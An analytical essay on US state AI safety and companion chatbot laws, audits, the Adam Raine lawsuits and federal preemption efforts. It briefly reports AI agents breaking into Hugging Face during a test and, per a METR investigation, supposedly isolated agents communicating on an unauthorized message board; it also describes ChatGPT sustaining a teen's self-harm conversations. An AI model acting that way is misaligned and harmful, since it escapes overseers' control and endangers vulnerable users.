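New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws share one template.

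Lawyers disagree about exactly how close New York's law is. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that New York counts a risk as catastrophic only above 100 casualties and covers only models with computing costs above $100 million. The cost test was in the original bill, so they may be describing the text before it was amended.

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Much of it repeats SB 53 word for word. Its main addition is a yearly outside audit. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as New York does, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported the Illinois bill, as did Anthropic.

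### Barcott's case for outside auditors

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barcott opened his 28 October article with the incident. He wrote that it had made the world aware of an urgent need for safeguards, and argued that independent auditors were a key part of them.

Barcott wants independent verification organizations (IVOs) to do a job for AI similar to the one accounting firms do in finance. Accounting firms check the books of large companies and stake their reputations on the result, so investors can rely on the figures. A firm that makes a serious mistake may not survive. Barcott gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the energy company's fraud came to light. IVOs would have enough access to a developer's internal systems to confirm that it follows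 its safety protocols and the law.

Barcott then describes four new laws from three states. He identifies them correctly, but he makes them sound further along than they are.

Barcott writes that Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend legislation to license IVOs, and that legislators should be considering a licensing bill in early 2027. But Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders only a study of whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission has to consider licensing only if it decides to recommend a framework. Its report was due on 1 November, four days after Barcott's article came out. The bill had wide support. Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes IVOs, gave the votes as 84 to 14 and 40 to 0.

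Illinois has the only audit requirement of the three states. Barcott writes that it applies to frontier developers, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits it to large frontier developers. He also omits that no developer has to hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. He calls the audit mandate the foundation of the act, but it depends on the framework and reporting duties that Illinois took from California, since the auditor's main task is to check compliance with them.

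In Illinois, the developer must give the auditor access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy.

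Barcott presents the two California laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 as creating audit standards and a licensing process. He does not mention that neither law requires anyone to undergo an audit. SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). It gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

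AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and registering requires less than getting a license usually does. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors must pay a fee, disclose their methods and follow rules on independence, but do not have to pass a state exam. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. From 2029, the law bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. Barcott writes that they may not conduct "an AI audit", which is too broad. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

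| Law | Who must have an audit | Who approves the auditor | What is public | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly | No one; the developer chooses a competent auditor | Summary and redacted audit report | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No one | The state designates IVOs | Criteria for designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No one | Auditors register with the state | Details of registered auditors | 1 January 2029 |
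| Virginia HB 797 | No one | Undecided | – | Study due 1 November 2026 |

### How far the accounting comparison holds

Barcott overstates what financial auditors do when he writes that because of them, "The quarterlies filed by Apple and IBM are true." American companies must have their annual accounts audited, but their quarterly reports get only a limited review. Even a full audit offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, that the accounts contain no major errors.

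Arthur Andersen is also an awkward example for an argument about reputation, because the firm had a strong reputation to lose and approved Enron's books anyway. It had survived an earlier scandal at another client, Waste Management. A criminal conviction for destroying Enron documents put it out of business, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The case is a good argument for close supervision of auditors, and so for laws like AB 1405, but Illinois has no equivalent.

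Industry groups have focused on the lack of standards for AI audits. Accountants, by comparison, check a company's books against detailed rules that the company did not write. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. Laura Bennett of the Chamber told legislators that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. At the same hearing, the coalition's Eleveld called the bill "a good first step" and said business would not work without audited accounts.

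Bennett is right about the current state of the field. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase borrowed from accounting, but nobody has agreed on such standards for frontier AI. The timetable makes this worse, because Illinois's audits start on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before California's register takes effect.

But this is a better argument for writing standards than for avoiding audits. In the 1930s, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold securities to the public, and American accountants did not adopt their generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s. The Chamber also opposed an earlier version of SB 813 that would have had a seven-member state commission write AI standards. It reasonably complained that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses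 AI. Legislators dropped the commission and told the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Developers pay their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing. Illinois bans either party from having a financial interest in the other and does not let payment depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for outside evaluators, which would address the problem more directly.

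An earlier version of AB 1405 banned auditors for 12 months from taking a job with a company they audited. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. After Enron, Congress put a one-year restriction on auditors moving into a client's top financial jobs, so California's rule for AI is looser than the federal one for accounting.

The comparison is weakest on what an audit can detect. Illinois auditors will check whether a developer followed its framework and whether its internal controls work, but they do not have to test the model or judge the framework's quality. A company could pass by following its procedures perfectly, even if it had set a very high threshold for danger.

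The Hugging Face break-in shows where such an audit might help. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. An auditor who examined the company's controls beforehand might have found the poor isolation. The Illinois law requires frameworks to address models that get around oversight during internal use, so an audit would cover this. But a yearly check of procedures could easily miss a fault in one test, and it would not predict how the agents would use it.

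Outsiders have found serious problems by testing systems directly. The California committee's analysis cites an audit of the booking software that American Airlines supplied to other airlines, which found that the program listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is much harder, but a compliance audit doesn't show whether the model has them. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under a draft federal bill from the same month, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed IVOs would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. Either approach would do more for safety than the audits Illinois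 has ordered.

### The White House deadline

Some companies may have auditors long before 2028. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know which standards the auditors will apply.

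The commitments are voluntary. Illinois lets developers satisfy its act by following a federal rule, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. Voluntary commitments probably do not meet that test, in which case large developers will still need an Illinois audit in 2028.

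## Companion chatbot laws and the federal attempts to override the states

Companion chatbot laws address harm to individual users, while the frontier safety laws address disasters that could kill dozens of people at once. Only California and New York had companion chatbot laws at the end of 2025, but twelve states had them by September 2026. Barcott wrote at length about the death of a California teenager, one of the best-known cases behind these laws.

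### Barcott on the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, at age 16. He had started using ChatGPT for homework the previous September and came to confide in it. In March 2025, he wrote to it, "You're my only friend, to be honest," according to transcripts from his family quoted by Tuquero (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August. Barcott read their 40-page complaint and published a long article about it in The AI Humanist on 6 September. He argued that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o, the model Raine was using, to keep people talking. It stored personal details, used sympathetic phrases such as "I'm here for you" and kept offering to continue. When Raine considered telling his mother how he felt, ChatGPT described holding back as "honestly wise".

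Barcott also blamed the safety systems. OpenAI had programmed the model to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" on the user's part. The family's lawyers say the company's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, yet OpenAI never stopped a conversation. Barcott contrasted this with how readily ChatGPT refuses to reproduce song lyrics. According to the complaint, OpenAI tested the model's safety with single prompts, although it built the product for long conversations.

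He traced these failures to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Altman later moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google. The complaint, citing press reports, says this squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week.

The point about testing is the most convincing, because a model can handle a first question well and still fail after hundreds of messages. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Barcott's account of the motive is weaker. He wrote that longer conversations mean more advertising revenue, but ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time. He also suggested that Raine's replies were teaching the chatbot to hold Raine's attention by discussing suicide. A chatbot adapts to what is in a conversation, but it does not normally retrain on one user's replies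 during that conversation.

Barcott's claim that the boardroom fight "led to" Raine's death goes well beyond his evidence, which is mostly one side's legal complaint. He acknowledged this at the end, calling the article an opinion post based largely on the work of the family's lawyers. The article also has two small errors. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, not 13 April, and Raine lived in Southern California, not Northern.

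OpenAI had not yet answered the suit when Barcott wrote. In November 2025 it told the court that Raine's death was "not caused by ChatGPT", as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Barcott had called the referrals "perfunctory". The two accounts are partly compatible, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still continue a dangerous conversation.

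On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which requires them to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless.

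Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their filings contain long identical passages.

### What SB 243 requires

California's SB 243 was already before the legislature when Raine died, and Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It has no size threshold, but it excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because people don't use it only for office work and many also confide in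 it.

If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly state that it is not one. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details of that protocol. At a minimum, the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

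When operators know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data. These numbers will be hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that few users were in crisis or that the operator failed to notice those who were.

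Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. This makes private enforcement much firmer than under AB 2013, the training data law.

The law's referral rule alone probably would not have helped Raine, since OpenAI says it made over 100 referrals. Barcott reported that Raine spent three to four hours a day with ChatGPT, so he might have seen one break reminder a day, if OpenAI knew his age. The broader duty to prevent harmful content is more relevant, but the law sets no standard for how well a protocol has to work.

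SB 243 also does not regulate most of the design choices that Barcott blamed. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, addressed features that encourage heavier use and required AI notices for all users at the start of a conversation and every three hours. Another California Legislature analysis describes provisions for independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Legislators removed all of these provisions, but some summaries, including one by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), still list the audits among the law's requirements.

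Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support for the bill over what they called "industry-friendly exemptions", according to ArcaMax. The trade group TechNet opposed the bill anyway.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

The advocates preferred AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which Newsom vetoed on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of specified harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. SB 243 instead requires operators to have a protocol.

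Newsom wrote that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, as quoted in F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (2025). Bauer-Kahan replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill targeted the most harmful features, including erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools.

Newsom's concern was reasonable, because developers cannot yet guarantee that a general-purpose model will never produce harmful content, and a cautious company might have shut out everyone under 18. But that concern supports narrowing the test, and SB 243 has no equivalent test. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, concluded that the governor had largely sided with tech groups that lobbied aggressively on both bills.

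The Transparency Coalition's 2025 annual report correctly credits California with a new law on AI chat products. But because the report is organized around enacted laws, a reader could miss that California chose this law over a stronger bill, AB 1064. Barcott's newsletter was more openly political. While both bills awaited a decision, he published a "Memo to Newsom" that presented AI as a rare issue on which progressive Democrats and Trump supporters agree.

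### Twelve states, and a dispute over wording

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared all the laws passed by 1 September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

| Requirement | States |
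|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to AI | All twelve |
| Have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | All twelve |
| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Escalate repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Estimate users' ages | Colorado; Georgia for some sexual content risks |
| Never let the chatbot claim to be human | Washington for all users; several others for minors |
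| Keep minors away from chatbots foreseeably capable of listed harms | Connecticut |

Connecticut has therefore adopted much the same test that Newsom rejected. If companies respond by shutting out the state's teenagers in 2027, his prediction will look right.

Unlike California's final text, many of the newer laws also address engagement. They generally require reasonable measures to prevent emotional dependence and manipulative features, such as points or rewards for continued use.

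In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that shared the structure of Oregon's SB 1546 but added protections for companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, an exemption that could have covered Meta and Google. The bills also restricted lawsuits, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Jai Jaisimha, the Transparency Coalition's co-founder, said that many attorneys general lack the staff and have to ask for money.

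The sharpest disagreement was over when the rules for minors apply. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's covered only "an account holder who is a minor". Jaisimha called such provisions a "technical loophole", because a company could strongly suspect that a user was a child and still not have to apply the extra protections for minors.

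He is right about Arizona's wording, which left out any child who used a chatbot without an account. He is partly right about Hawaii's, because requiring actual knowledge gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages, but "reasonable certainty" could cover a company whose own data made a user's age obvious. California's SB 243 has a similar weakness, since its duties toward minors depend on what the operator "knows".

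The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, made nearly the opposite complaint, saying Hawaii's wording could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users' behavior. Its vice president Koustubh Bagchi said there was no way to verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive".

The quoted Hawaii wording doesn't require an age check, and a company that knows nothing about its users has little reason to worry about it. The Chamber's claim is stronger for a company that already holds data hinting at users' ages and might collect more to be safe. It is strongest for Colorado's final law, which requires "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age. Checking an identity document is more intrusive than estimating age from existing account data, but both use personal information. Legislators can't close Jaisimha's loophole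 completely without accepting some of the downside Bagchi describes.

As a compromise, most of the twelve laws apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Of the six states in the dispute, only Arizona was missing from the September list.

Google publicly supported the Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona bills. *Six states, one playbook* took their similar wording as a sign of coordination, and Bagchi said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see", though he had seen no model bill. The coalition also writes model bills, so shared text alone is a poor reason to reject a bill.

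### The moratorium

State chatbot laws might have had no force if Congress had kept a clause in its 2025 budget bill. The version that the House passed in May would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. It made exceptions for laws that made AI easier to deploy, criminal laws, and general rules that treated AI like comparable technology. A state could still have passed a law like SB 243, but could not have enforced it.

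In June 2025 Barcott reported that 260 state lawmakers, from both parties and all fifty states, had written to Congress to oppose the clause. They made up less than 4% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so the letter is better evidence of how widely the opposition had spread than of how many legislators shared it.

The coalition called the moratorium a "gag order". The phrase is inexact, because legislators could still have debated and passed AI bills, but it fairly describes the practical effect. Few legislators would have spent a session on a law that nobody could enforce until 2035.

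Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause to fit the Senate's budget rules by making federal broadband money depend on a state's compliance. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter, five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Opposition to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, was weaker than the vote suggests, because many senators who supported preemption voted to remove the clause once the compromise had collapsed.

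### From the executive order to December 2026

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, and agencies to consider withholding some funds from states that had them. It also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules.

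In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and that it bar states from regulating how companies develop models. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June addressed a different issue, the safety of frontier models. California's SB 53 could serve as a template for national rules on frontier model safety.

By early December Congress had not enacted a general override, and the White House's voluntary agreement with six AI companies does not displace state law.

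### The case for one national rule

The twelve chatbot laws illustrate what companies dislike about state regulation. Five cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others apply only to bots that have a continuing relationship with the user. A company offering one chatbot nationwide has to work out which definitions it meets, how often to show each notice, when to estimate ages and what to do after a user ignores a crisis referral. It must repeat this work whenever a legislature amends its law, even though some of it makes nobody safer.

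Compliance burdens small firms most. A lawyer's analysis of twelve statutes costs about the same for a company with ten employees as for Google, which can spread the cost over far more customers. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, but SB 243 applies to any operator and allows damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Rules meant to restrain the largest companies could protect them from competition.

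Another argument for a federal override is democratic accountability. Developers often prefer to build one product for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone. If that state is California, people in Ohio cannot vote out the legislators who wrote the rule. The Constitution also gives Congress power over interstate commerce, partly to prevent states from obstructing a national market, and an AI model served from a distant data center is plainly an interstate product.

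That is a stronger argument for Congress to act than for courts to strike down state laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state AI law can therefore survive even if it changes how companies elsewhere do business.

The coalition's best answer is that no national rule exists to replace the state laws, since the main federal framework for AI risk is voluntary. The moratorium would have removed state duties without creating federal ones, which would have ended the patchwork but left most of the country with no AI-specific rules. Congress can also learn from state laws. California left engagement features out of SB 243, but other states' laws cover them, so it may be possible to compare the results in a few years.

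This answer rebuts the case for the moratorium, but not the case for preemption in general. A preemptive federal chatbot law at least as protective as the best state laws would help both small companies and children in the 38 states that have no chatbot law. A federal minimum that states could exceed would also protect those children, though companies would still face some differences between state laws.

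### Was child safety treated differently?

Federal officials gave child safety more room as their proposals developed, though each exemption had limits.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Child safety |
|---|---|---|
| House budget clause, May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | No specific exemption |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Five-year pause tied to federal money | Exempt unless a law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
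| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure over funding | Exempt from the proposed federal law only |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Override of unduly burdensome laws | General child protection laws exempt |

Blackburn abandoned the Senate compromise because she thought it did too little to protect children and others who needed it. The burden test was a serious problem because almost any rule that makes a chatbot safer for children puts some burden on the company that runs it. The executive order's exemption only limits what the president's advisers may ask Congress to override, and does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. The March recommendations protect general laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, but it is unclear whether they would protect a law written specifically for chatbots.

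Even if a federal override included a generous exemption for children, it might leave only part of SB 243 in force. Its suicide protocol and its notice that a chatbot is not human apply to users of every age, as do the laws in New York and Rhode Island, which have no special rules for minors.
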